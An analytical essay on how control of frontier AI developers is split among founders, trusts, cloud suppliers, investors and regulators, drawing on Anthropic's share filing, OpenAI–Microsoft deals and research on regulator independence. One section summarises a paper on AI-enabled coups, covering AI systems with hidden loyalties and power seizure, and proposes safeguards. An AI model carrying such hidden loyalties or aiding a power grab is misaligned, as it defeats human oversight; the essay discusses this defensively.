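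The founders' share of the company is much smaller than their share of the vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5 per cent of Anthropic, so the company has roughly 17 billion shares. The founders hold about 1.7 billion, or about a tenth. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake. If they all do, they will own about 2 per cent of Anthropic and still control 50.1 per cent of the vote.

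This is odd by the usual logic of corporate law, which gives votes to owners because they lose money when the company makes bad decisions. Anthropic would reply that the arrangement is deliberate, because someone with a small stake has less to gain from a profitable but dangerous product. But the founders also lose less if they run the company badly, and public investors cannot remove them. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that shares of technology companies with several classes of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. That suggests investors don't usually suffer, but founders of unusually promising companies are the ones who can demand extra votes, which may explain the higher returns.

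The trust's share has no end date, but the founders' share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. According to Libnanews, Anthropic then waits another 450 days before taking the share back without payment. After the lapse, ordinary shareholders will elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. This will be slow because, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will split into three groups, each serving three years.

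In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as now letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. Rijo notes that employees lose their Class E stock if they leave for a rival. On Mowshowitz's reading, investors once held the power to overrule the trust as protection against the trustees, and now the people the trust is meant to oversee hold much of it. The need for employees' consent is a real obstacle, but in 2023 OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive almost unanimously.

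Because the trust controls a majority of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the usual rule that independent directors choose board nominees. KSL reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that chooses them. The trust's power was designed as a check on management, but it has given the president a formal role in nominations that she would not otherwise have had.

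### Why companies drift from a social purpose

A 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, argues that arrangements like these will fail because they guard against the wrong people. It starts from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. Suppose a bidder wants to buy a company and make it more profitable by polluting. Many shareholders dislike pollution, but each holds so few shares that her decision to sell almost certainly won't affect the outcome. If stopping the pollution is worth $1,000 to a shareholder, and her shares have a one in 10,000 chance of being decisive, refusing to sell is worth only 10 cents to her. So she and almost everyone else accept the bidder's premium. The directors expect this, so they pollute first to keep the bidder away.

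The usual remedy is to take power away from shareholders, and both AI companies did so. But the Harvard chapter points out that Microsoft and the employees brought Altman back, not shareholders. The chapter uses the term "superstakeholders" for employees, suppliers or partners whom the company pays partly with a claim on future profits. An AI developer has more superstakeholders than most companies because it needs scarce researchers and enormous amounts of computing power. A charter that takes power from investors doesn't reduce the power of superstakeholders.

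The argument fits the events of 2023 well, but its predictions about what happens next are less clear because superstakeholders don't always want the same thing. Researchers who own stock may still resign over safety, as several at OpenAI did. Cloud companies want a developer to spend money on computing, which may not be the most profitable course for the developer. The theory would have stronger support if employees with more stock favoured riskier decisions than colleagues with less, but the evidence from one chaotic weekend can't establish that.

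If employees' equity threatens a company's mission, the company could protect the mission by paying them only in cash, but it would probably lose them. Few researchers would accept cash alone while rivals offer stock that might increase tenfold in value.

### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little, but add that they may also do too much. Nobody can dismiss guardians, and their pay cannot be tied to results because there is no agreed measure of benefit to humanity. Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals", who may harm both investors and the mission.

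Ben & Jerry's is the main example. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who would choose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For about two decades they settled their disputes in private. In July 2021 the board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Several US states sold their Unilever securities, customers with the opposite view started a boycott, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. The board's attempt to stop the sales led Unilever in 2022 to give the Israeli licensee everything it needed to continue them permanently, in Israel and the territories it controls.

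Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the board nearly destroyed the company in the name of safety, Altman returned, and some of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start potential competitors.

The two cases support the argument to different degrees. At Ben & Jerry's, the guardians clearly set off the chain of events that defeated them. OpenAI's investors had a frightening few days, but those who stayed have done very well, so it is fairer to say they were endangered than harmed. Whether the mission suffered depends on what would have happened if the board had left Altman alone. The safety researchers might have stayed, or they might already have been on their way out. The board did so much damage partly because it was too weak to keep the staff. If it had been able to keep them, the dismissal would have been an ordinary change of chief executive.

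Two decades of private settlements at Ben & Jerry's could also count in the guardians' favour. Successful objections get no press coverage, so failures look more common than they are. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that guardians may work well for long periods and that two cases are too few to settle the question. They also disclose that Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

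Their proposed safeguard is a "kill switch" like Anthropic's, which lets a supermajority of investors dismiss the guardians. They admit that this makes guardians less able to protect the public. They also doubt that a few companies with guardians would do much good, because companies without them would take the opportunities the others gave up. That objection is strong where rivals have similar models, but weaker if one company is well ahead, because its decision to hold back would delay the technology for everyone.

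The trust's designers had already conceded some of this. Morley and colleagues describe the stockholders' override as protection against the trustees' own mistakes, and call the arrangement a "modest experiment". They also argue that the trustees are accountable, since they face reappointment every year and both the company and groups of long-standing stockholders can sue to enforce the trust. But the other trustees decide on reappointment, and the trust does not exist to protect the company or its stockholders. A member of the public who thinks the trustees have neglected their duty has no obvious way to hold them accountable.

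Anthropic said in 2023 that it didn't expect its trust to intervene in ordinary business, where it thought safety and commercial success usually go together. It said the trust was for extreme events, and that it wasn't ready to recommend the structure to others. If the test of the trust is how it handles extreme events, we can learn very little about whether it works from a few years without one.

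### Whether insulation spreads power or moves it

Rules that keep investors out of a decision can still leave it to a small group. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, observes that the trust and the founders' company can together elect every director. The trust has five seats, one of them empty in October 2026, and there are seven founders. Around a dozen people can therefore choose the whole board of a company that KSL expected the market to value at $1.5 trillion. At OpenAI, an even smaller group, the Foundation's directors, chooses the board.

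Giving large investors more control would not necessarily have spread power more widely. Amazon and Google, which hold mostly non-voting stock in Anthropic, are already among the most powerful companies in the AI supply chain, and giving them votes would have concentrated power further. Limiting such investors' control can help keep a developer separate from its suppliers, at least formally.

Dividing control between two bodies is also better than giving it all to the founders, if the bodies are willing to disagree. Whether the trust is willing depends partly on its members. In 2023 the trustees included Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher. Of the original five, only Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation, remains. He now serves with the head of a national security think tank, Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist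 Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' reputations don't depend on Anthropic, which makes it easier for them to resign in protest. But they will still rely heavily on Anthropic's staff to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

The most important difference between the OpenAI and Anthropic arrangements is who must agree before the nonprofit or trust loses its powers. OpenAI wanted to end the nonprofit's control in 2024 but couldn't, because two elected state attorneys general had a say. At Anthropic, if Mowshowitz is right, the founders and employees could end the trust's powers themselves. The attorneys general are an imperfect check, since they have many other duties and reason to want a successful company in their state. But OpenAI cannot fire them or hire them away, and in 2025 they protected nonprofit control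 in a way the board's legal rights had not in 2023.

### Rules for the people at the top

A charter sets out who chooses the chief executive, but it usually contains much less about what the chief executive may do with the company's most capable AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that this gap could become dangerous. Anyone who seizes power today needs the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, officials and staff, who can refuse. AI that did their work would remove that obstacle. The paper's main concerns are AI systems that are loyal to one leader, systems with loyalties hidden by their makers, and a small group with exclusive access to the strongest capabilities.

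They want developers to adopt rules against using AI to seize power illegitimately before anyone can do so. Under these rules, AI systems would refuse to help anyone with this, including the head of the company that made them. Nobody could use the most powerful models without safeguards and a record of that use. Outside experts would check models for hidden loyalties, and several groups, including people outside the company, would have enough information to notice a breach.

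A chief executive who writes such rules can also rewrite them, so somebody else must be able to detect violations and act on them. Anthropic's trustees could ask to see the records, and a majority of directors could dismiss an executive who refused to provide them. At OpenAI, the Foundation's safety committee is the natural body to do this, but its clearest power is to stop a release, and a model that executives use only inside the company might never be released.

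When OpenAI's employees defeated its board in 2023, they showed that nobody could run the company without them. They would have had the same power if they had opposed Altman. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to have AI improve AI with ever less human help. If a company succeeds at that, several hundred researchers will no longer be able to put pressure on it by threatening to resign. Both the board and the chief executive would then be safer from a staff revolt.

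## Independent developers and their suppliers and investors

Charters and trusts determine who may give orders inside an AI company, but they do much less to limit the influence of the companies that sell it computing power. Amazon and Google together own 28.4 per cent of Anthropic, all in non-voting shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon has neither a board seat nor a board observer, according to Mint's *Explained*. Anthropic is formally independent of both companies, but it has promised to spend at least $224.5 billion on their computing power, and almost half of its revenue comes through them and Microsoft.

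### How a cloud partnership works

A developer needs computing power before it has the revenue to pay for it, and a cloud provider wants customers for its data centres and good models to sell. The provider usually starts by investing in the developer, often in instalments. Some of the money may come as a convertible note, a loan that the provider can swap for shares. In return, the developer promises to spend a minimum amount on the provider's cloud over several years, so part of the investment returns to the provider as sales.

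Exclusivity terms can require the developer to rent computing power from only one provider, or allow only one provider to offer its models. OpenAI could buy from other clouds well before it could sell through them. A revenue share gives one partner a percentage of what the other earns, and technology rights let the provider build the developer's models into its own products. Under distribution terms, the provider lists the models in its catalogue, where businesses can buy them through their existing accounts. The provider bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest.

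### Following the money between Amazon and Anthropic

In April 2026 Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years in return for up to five gigawatts of capacity, and Amazon announced the same terms. Anthropic later gave the minimum as $110 billion in the filing for its share sale.

| Direction | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon to Anthropic, before April 2026 | $8 billion | Partly convertible notes |
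| Amazon to Anthropic, April 2026 | $5 billion | Paid at once |
| Amazon to Anthropic, later | Up to $20 billion | At least $15 billion comes in $5 billion instalments, as Anthropic reaches computing-capacity milestones |
| Anthropic to Amazon, by April 2036 | At least $110 billion | Anthropic must pay any shortfall, and can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach |

In their accounts of the filing, Mint reports that Amazon has paid $13 billion so far, and Hindustan Times reports about $18 billion. Both give a maximum of $33 billion, so the higher figure probably includes a first $5 billion of the later money.

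Critics call such deals circular, and this one partly is. If Amazon invests the full $33 billion and Anthropic spends only the minimum, Amazon's money could cover 30 per cent of that spending. Anthropic would have to get the other $77 billion from customers or other investors. The spending would average $11 billion a year, so Amazon's investment would pay for about the first three years, when a young developer most needs help.

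Payments from Anthropic's customers have since come to cover most of the cost. In 2025 Anthropic took in about $4.6 billion and spent $7.33 billion on computing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it took in $16.3 billion and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Anthropic therefore needs investors' cash less than it did, but it still needs computing from its suppliers.

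Sales of Claude, Anthropic's model, through customers' cloud accounts rose from 11 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 48 per cent, or about $7.8 billion, in the first half of 2026. Fees to the partners that resell Claude rose by $2.7 billion from almost nothing. If nearly all of those fees went to the three big clouds, they kept about $35 of every $100 that customers spent on Claude this way. Anthropic spent 55 per cent of its revenue on computing, so another $55 went to its suppliers, mostly the same few companies, leaving about $10 for salaries and everything else. These are averages, and the clouds' share is smaller if other resellers earned much of the fees.

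The minimum payment also makes it less attractive for Anthropic to switch suppliers. Suppose Anthropic needs $11 billion of computing in a year and has already promised to spend all of that with Amazon, and a rival offers the same capacity for $8 billion. Switching would have saved Anthropic $3 billion if it hadn't made the promise, but now it would owe Amazon the full $11 billion as well as the rival's $8 billion. Rules that make it easier to move data between clouds wouldn't remove this cost. Rivals can still compete for whatever Anthropic needs above the minimum, which could be a lot if its business keeps growing at near its current rate.

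### Money with conditions

Google invested $10 billion in Anthropic in April 2026 and promised another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Rijo found that the contracts let Google tie this money to revenue, but Anthropic blacked out the targets.

Google can't order Anthropic to release a model, because Google's shares carry no votes. But if Anthropic delayed a release for safety reasons, it could miss a revenue target and lose access to billions of dollars. The strength of this incentive to release on time depends on the targets, which aren't public. If Anthropic is just short of one, the money could matter in every argument about a release date, but a target it has already met creates no pressure.

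Google Cloud (2026) announced on 6 April that it would also provide Anthropic with multiple gigawatts of capacity on TPUs, the AI chips Google designs, starting in 2027. Some of this capacity will come through Broadcom, which helps design the chips. Anthropic called the deal its largest computing commitment to date.

Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and also lends it the rent, which gives Anthropic more time to pay and makes Broadcom a creditor as well as a supplier. Under an agreement for up to $42 billion, Rijo reports, an Anthropic subsidiary can pay its quarterly fees with notes, so Broadcom extends the credit without advancing cash. Broadcom adds interest to the debt each quarter at 9 per cent a year, so $100 of rent would become about $156 if Anthropic left it unpaid for five years. New notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period" carry 13 per cent interest.

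Selling shares to the public gave Anthropic another source of capital. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). It raised another $26 billion privately from AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, so companies that supply AI hardware or computing power provided about a quarter of the new money. Because public investors can't supply chips, the sale did more to meet Anthropic's need for capital than its need for computing capacity.

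### How Microsoft and OpenAI changed their terms

Microsoft's exclusive rights over OpenAI shrank in stages. OpenAI (2025) announced in October 2025 that Microsoft had given up its right of first refusal, which had let it claim OpenAI's computing business before any rival could. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services and still could not sell its API through other clouds, except to US national security customers.

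Several terms depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. For example, Microsoft's exclusive rights would end once OpenAI reached AGI. But OpenAI could no longer declare this on its own, because an independent panel of experts had to verify the claim.

When OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon in February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their own agreement had not changed. Azure would still host every "stateless" API call (a request handled without any memory of earlier ones), including calls that came from OpenAI's work with Amazon. Microsoft would also continue to receive part of OpenAI's revenue from partnerships with other clouds. OpenAI could therefore find customers through Amazon, but Microsoft's machines would handle many of their requests.

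Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Clouds that may offer OpenAI's API | Azure, with an exception for US national security customers | Any cloud, though products ship first on Azure |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel verifies AGI | The same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |
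| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of its sales of OpenAI's models | None |

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes the change in the last row as what Microsoft got in return for ending exclusivity. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) puts the share that OpenAI pays at 20 per cent. Microsoft had also been paying OpenAI 20 per cent of its Azure revenue from OpenAI's models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years*.

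If Microsoft sells $10 billion of OpenAI's models in a year (an invented figure), OpenAI now loses $2 billion it would have received under the old terms. Microsoft probably still takes 20 per cent of OpenAI's sales through other clouds until OpenAI reaches the cap, so OpenAI would need about $2.5 billion of those sales to recover the money, before the other clouds' fees and the cost of running the models. The freedom to sell elsewhere is therefore valuable only if Amazon's and Google's customers buy a lot.

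OpenAI also gave up the link between AGI and its payments to Microsoft. Under the October terms, a declaration of AGI would have ended the revenue share only if the panel agreed, and Microsoft would have had a strong reason to contest it. OpenAI now has a fixed end date and a cap on the payments instead, which is probably better for a company that wants to sell shares.

### What the competition authorities found

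Most of these terms became public only in 2025 and 2026. In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information. A year later, its staff reported the consultation, control and exclusivity rights mentioned earlier. They also found that the cloud companies had required developers to spend much of the investment on the investor's own services, and that some had received confidential technical and financial information about their partners.

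The staff worried that the partnerships could raise developers' switching costs, limit rivals' access to computing power and engineers, and give the cloud providers information that others lacked. They did not accuse any company of breaking the law. Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who became chairman days later, supported publishing the facts but objected to the part about possible harms. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic has since confirmed one of the staff's concerns in a filing that warns investors that the cloud providers can see its pricing and commercial terms and may favour their own models.

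The British competition authority, the CMA, asked whether the partnerships were mergers. Under UK law, two businesses can merge without either buying the other outright. There are three levels of control:

- Material influence is the ability to affect a company's commercial policy. A minority shareholder can have it, and the CMA can count board seats and commercial agreements as evidence.
- De facto control is the ability to determine that policy in practice, without a majority of votes.
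- A controlling interest normally means a majority of votes.

Reaching any level for the first time, or moving up a level, can count as a merger. The businesses must also be large enough, measured by the target's UK sales or by their combined share of supply in a market.

None of the partnerships qualified for a merger investigation by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA closed the Amazon–Anthropic case in September 2024 because Anthropic's UK sales were too small and the two companies did not meet the market-share test. In November it decided that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025, after about fifteen months of work, it decided that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained de facto control.

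The Microsoft decision is the most revealing. The CMA opened the case in December 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board crisis, and thought Microsoft's influence was strong. But that influence dated from 2019, and the CMA could not go back that far because it has only about four months to act once a merger becomes public. Influence that grows within the same level of control doesn't count as a new merger. The CMA also took into account that OpenAI had started to rely less on Microsoft for computing power. Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, warned that the decision did not give the partnership a clean bill of health.

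The legal test is whether one company can steer another, and it applies to one pair of companies at a time. Three cloud providers may each have too little influence over a developer to meet the test, even if the developer can't reach most of its customers without the three of them. The test also gives investors a reason to take their gains in forms other than shares. Amazon would own 23.8 per cent of Anthropic if it converted all its notes, but Asianet Newsable reports that Amazon chose not to waive a cap on its holding. Amazon keeps the financial exposure of a larger shareholder without owning the shares.

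Sales thresholds work particularly badly in AI because a developer can become important to its suppliers and rivals before it sells much in any one country. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was fourteen times its revenue a year earlier. If the CMA looked at a new deal between Amazon and Anthropic now, it might well reach a different conclusion about Anthropic's size, but it would still need to find that Amazon had gained influence over the company.

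### Control without ownership

The economist Cecilia Rikap argues in *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* (2024) that the largest technology companies direct the work of organisations they don't own, including start-ups and universities. They do this by supplying cloud services, funding young companies, and employing or collaborating with leading researchers. On her account, the outside organisations carry much of the risk of new research, while the large companies obtain a disproportionate share of the knowledge and profit.

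*Big AI* (van der Vlist, Helmond and Ferrari, 2024) examines the products, investments and partnerships of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Each company offers computing power, tools for building AI, ready-made models and a marketplace for applications, all designed to work together. A start-up that trains a model with one provider's tools and sells it in that provider's marketplace can find it very hard to leave, even if it has many customers and no shareholder in common with the provider.

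This research explains forms of influence that shareholdings don't show. Anthropic's Amazon contract covers several generations of Amazon's Trainium chips, so its engineers will spend years writing software that runs well on them but is less useful on other hardware. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that moving to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its computing less efficient. This dependence can shape what Anthropic builds without any instruction from Amazon.

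But "control" is probably too strong a word for this influence. Many suppliers influence how their customers work, and a company that depends on Microsoft's office software is not under Microsoft's control. Showing control would take a case in which a developer gave up something it wanted because a cloud provider insisted. OpenAI's years of exclusive sales through Azure come close, since OpenAI later paid to end them. Anthropic's behaviour is evidence against control, since it calls Amazon its primary training and cloud provider but has made a larger minimum commitment to Google, over fewer years.

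### Dependence in both directions

The cloud providers also have a lot to lose. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic account for about half of the $2 trillion in future business that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle have under contract. A single Anthropic deal, which the report values at $200 billion, made up more than 40 per cent of Google's total. Anthropic's filing gives a firm minimum of $114.5 billion, so the larger figure probably includes less certain spending. Oracle's share price fell 45 per cent in the months after it announced a $300 billion contract with OpenAI.

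Suppliers have also built infrastructure that is hard to reuse. Amazon dedicated a data-centre campus called Rainier to Anthropic's models. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $158 billion at the issue price, so it would lose money as an investor if its conduct as a supplier damaged Anthropic.

Anthropic has spread its purchases, too. According to Hindustan Times, it has minimum commitments of $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, has $161.2 billion of equipment leases with Broadcom, and may spend up to $120.5 billion on computing power from SpaceX's AI business. Observer, describing an earlier and smaller version of the SpaceX deal, reported that Anthropic could largely cancel it on 90 days' notice. A contract that Anthropic can largely cancel is much closer to a real alternative than one that requires payment regardless of use.

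Supply is less diversified than a list of five suppliers suggests. Google and Broadcom, which work together on TPUs, account for half of the total even if the SpaceX deal runs to its full value. A second cloud provider also helps little when the shortage is further upstream. Anthropic reports that TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand, which affects both Amazon's and Google's chips.

*Power Imbalance, Mutual Dependence, and Constraint Absorption* (Tiziana Casciaro and Mikołaj Piskorski, 2005) separates two quantities that earlier research had conflated. Power imbalance (Emerson's "power advantage") is the difference between the two sides' dependence on each other, and mutual dependence is the sum. The table applies both measures to Microsoft and OpenAI, using invented scores out of 10.

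| Period | OpenAI's dependence | Microsoft's dependence | Imbalance | Mutual dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 11 |
| 2023 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Late 2026 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 11 |

The imbalance fell between 2019 and 2023 because Microsoft came to need OpenAI's models for its own products, while OpenAI depended on Microsoft as much as before. By late 2026 both had found other partners. The imbalance is almost the same in the last two rows, but a break that would have been disastrous for both companies in 2023 would be only very expensive in 2026.

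Casciaro and Piskorski tested the difference between mutual and lopsided dependence using mergers between US public companies in different industries from 1985 to 2000. Mergers were more common where industries depended heavily on each other and less common where the dependence was lopsided. They argue that two companies that need each other both gain from a closer tie, while a company that depends less on the other has little reason to give up its advantage. Cloud partnerships are not full mergers, and the study measured dependence between whole industries, so it can't predict how a particular pair of companies will behave. But the results suggest that mutual dependence leads to tighter deals. Microsoft and OpenAI fit this reasonably well until 2025, and Cen and colleagues found an investment tie between them in every month of their data.

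The mutual dependence between Amazon and Anthropic also does little to protect other companies. Two partners that need each other will usually settle their differences, but they may do so in ways that harm others. A smaller developer that wants computing power from Amazon is bidding against Anthropic, in which Amazon has a $158 billion stake.

### After OpenAI's exclusivity ended

OpenAI's release from exclusivity is a rare chance to test Emerson's prediction that the weaker side wins better terms when it gains new alternatives. The order of events fits the prediction fairly well. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal in October 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI raised its commitment to Amazon's cloud by $100 billion. In April, Microsoft gave up exclusive sales and accepted a cap on its revenue share. The formal right mattered because it controlled OpenAI's access to other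 suppliers, and OpenAI won the April changes after that access opened up. But having other suppliers was not enough to end Azure's exclusivity over OpenAI's API, which February's joint statement left in place until Microsoft agreed to give it up.

Other explanations are possible. OpenAI had grown so much that it might have won better terms anyway. Microsoft also benefited from the new terms, because it now keeps all of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models. And it may have been more willing to give up exclusivity because it had found alternatives. It sells Claude on Azure, Anthropic has promised it $44.9 billion, and since October 2025 it has been free to pursue AGI without OpenAI.

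OpenAI's spending had barely changed when the exclusivity ended. The Decoder reported soon afterwards that OpenAI expected to spend about $45 billion on servers in 2026, most of it with Microsoft. This isn't strong evidence against a change, because OpenAI couldn't move contracts and data centres of that size in a few weeks. The prices OpenAI pays Microsoft in new contracts, or a dispute in which it refused a Microsoft demand, would be better evidence. OpenAI has postponed its own share sale until 2027, so it hasn't had to publish accounts like Anthropic's.

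The gain for customers is more definite, because a company that keeps its data with Amazon or Google no longer has to deal with Microsoft to build on OpenAI's models. Such a company depends less on Azure but just as much on OpenAI as before.

Microsoft also kept the licence that had strengthened its position in the 2023 board crisis. The licence is no longer exclusive, but it runs through 2032. If OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft again, Microsoft could still give them OpenAI's models to work on.

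## Regulators and outside evaluators

A state regulator or an outside evaluator doesn't own shares in an AI company or rent it computing power, so it ought to be freer to object than an investor or a supplier. There is little evidence on this from AI so far, because the oldest American state law on frontier AI safety has been in force for less than a year. But economists and political scientists have spent decades studying formally independent bodies in other fields, mainly central banks and agencies that regulate things like telephone networks and medicines.

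### Scoring independence on paper

Governments have a reason to stimulate the economy before an election even if prices rise afterwards, so many give their central bank some legal protection from ministers. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, measured that protection in up to 72 countries. They scored 16 features of each bank's charter from 0 (least independent) to 1 and combined the scores using weights they thought plausible.

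| What the law covers | Weight |
|---|---|
| The governor's appointment, dismissal and term of office | 0.20 |
| Who sets monetary policy and who wins disputes about it | 0.15 |
| The priority given to stable prices | 0.15 |
| Limits on lending to the government | 0.50 |

In a hypothetical bank, the governor serves for five years (0.50). The cabinet chooses the governor (0.25), can dismiss them only for reasons unrelated to policy (0.83), and may give them another government job (0). These scores average 0.395 and add 0.2 × 0.395 = 0.079 to the index. Extending the term to more than eight years would add 0.025.

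A central bank's score for legal independence can mean little in practice. Argentina's central bank was above the median in the 1980s, and the law gave its governor a four-year term. But by tradition, governors offered to resign whenever the government or the finance minister changed, and from 1950 to 1989 they lasted about 13 months on average.

Cukierman and colleagues therefore also measured actual independence, using how often central bank governors changed and a questionnaire answered by monetary specialists in 23 countries. Neither measure closely matched the legal index. Across all the countries, the rank correlation between legal independence and turnover was about zero. Greater legal independence went with lower inflation in the industrial countries but not in developing countries, where frequent changes of governor went with higher inflation.

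Turnover is an imperfect measure too. A governor may last for decades by doing what ministers want, as Cukierman and colleagues suspect happened in Iceland, Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom. High inflation may also lead governments to dismiss governors, so turnover may be partly a result of inflation.

*The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi, 2005) adapted the method to 106 regulators in 17 European countries. Its index gives equal weight to the status of the agency's head, the status of its board, its relationship with government and parliament, its control over money and staff, and its regulatory powers. About a fifth of the regulators scored 0 because a ministry regulated directly. The highest score was 0.83.

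Regulators of telecommunications and electricity scored about twice as high for formal independence as those responsible for food, medicines and the environment. Gilardi argues that companies won't spend heavily on cables and power stations if a government might change the rules after they have invested, and that an independent regulator reassures them. If he is right, governments have often granted independence to attract investment. An AI safety regulator would exist to restrain its industry, so governments may have less reason to make it independent.

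The choice of weights is also open to challenge. Hanretty and Koop, in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, criticised the existing indices and used data on 175 agencies to estimate how well each legal provision indicates an agency's overall formal independence. Rules on whether the head may hold another public office were a strong indicator, and the source of the agency's funding was a very weak one. Funding may still matter a great deal in practice, even though it is a poor guide to the rest of the statute.

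### From the statute to practice

Researchers disagree about how much formal independence makes regulators independent in practice. In *De facto independence after delegation*, Maggetti (2007) studied 16 Western European regulators using fuzzy-set analysis, which scores each agency from 0 to 1 on how fully it belongs to categories such as "formally independent" and "independent in practice". Maggetti found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice, since some agencies scored higher in practice than on paper and others scored lower. An agency's age, its membership of European networks and the number of veto players (actors whose agreement a government needs before it can act) had a decisive effect on its independence in practice.

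*The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) plots formal against actual independence for 16 regulators. Germany's financial regulator was more independent in practice than on paper, while the Dutch telecommunications regulator was less so. On average, each additional point of formal independence was associated with 0.37 more points of actual independence, with a standard error of 0.43. With so few agencies, the true relationship could be anything from somewhat negative to more than one for one. The study is therefore good evidence that formal and actual independence often differ, but weak evidence that formal independence has no effect.

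Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, studied a larger sample of 87 agencies in 17 Western European countries. They used the dates of 321 chief executives' terms to calculate how often an agency's head changed and how often a new head took over within six months after a change of government. They combined the two into one score for actual independence, then estimated the effect of formal independence on that score, allowing for other differences between countries.

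Formal independence predicted actual independence, but the effect was modest. An increase of one standard deviation in formal independence, a typical difference between agencies, raised actual independence by around 0.2 points, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. An increase of one standard deviation in a country's rule of law raised it by about 0.5 points. Germany's financial regulator scored almost 2.25 points higher on actual independence than Greece's. Hanretty and Koop estimated that going from no formal independence to the most in the sample would close less than half of that gap.

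Even this result is somewhat fragile. The evidence for an effect of formal independence fell just short of the usual statistical standards when counting new heads appointed within nine or twelve months of a change of government. The simple correlation between formal and actual independence was only 0.03, so the effect appears only after allowing for factors such as the rule of law. A sensible explanation is that Germany gives its regulators little formal independence but mostly leaves them alone, which hides the benefit of formal protection in a simple comparison.

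The two findings are compatible, because a legal protection can help on average without being necessary or sufficient in any particular agency. Hanretty and Koop's estimate is more useful to a legislature, which can rewrite an agency's statute in a year but can't change a country's respect for law that quickly.

Both of Hanretty and Koop's measures concern independence from politicians. Independence from the regulated industry is a separate matter, and probably more important for AI. Hanretty and Koop quote Maggetti's suggestion that an agency with little independence from politicians should be very independent of industry. If the reverse also holds, that would be worrying for AI, because a regulator that ministers leave alone might rely more heavily on companies for expertise and information.

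### What three states can demand

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a core template. Their strictest duties apply to companies that use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they identify and manage catastrophic risks, and must report serious incidents to the state.

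| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Lawsuits by private individuals | Safety staff can sue over retaliation | No | No |

Only the Illinois attorney general can bring a case under the state's AI safety act, so nobody else can do so if that office lacks the staff or the will. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives the reporting deadlines, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini compares who can sue.

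The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text of SB 315, gives different people access to different information:

- The public can read the framework, summaries of the risk assessments for each new model, and a redacted copy of the audit report.
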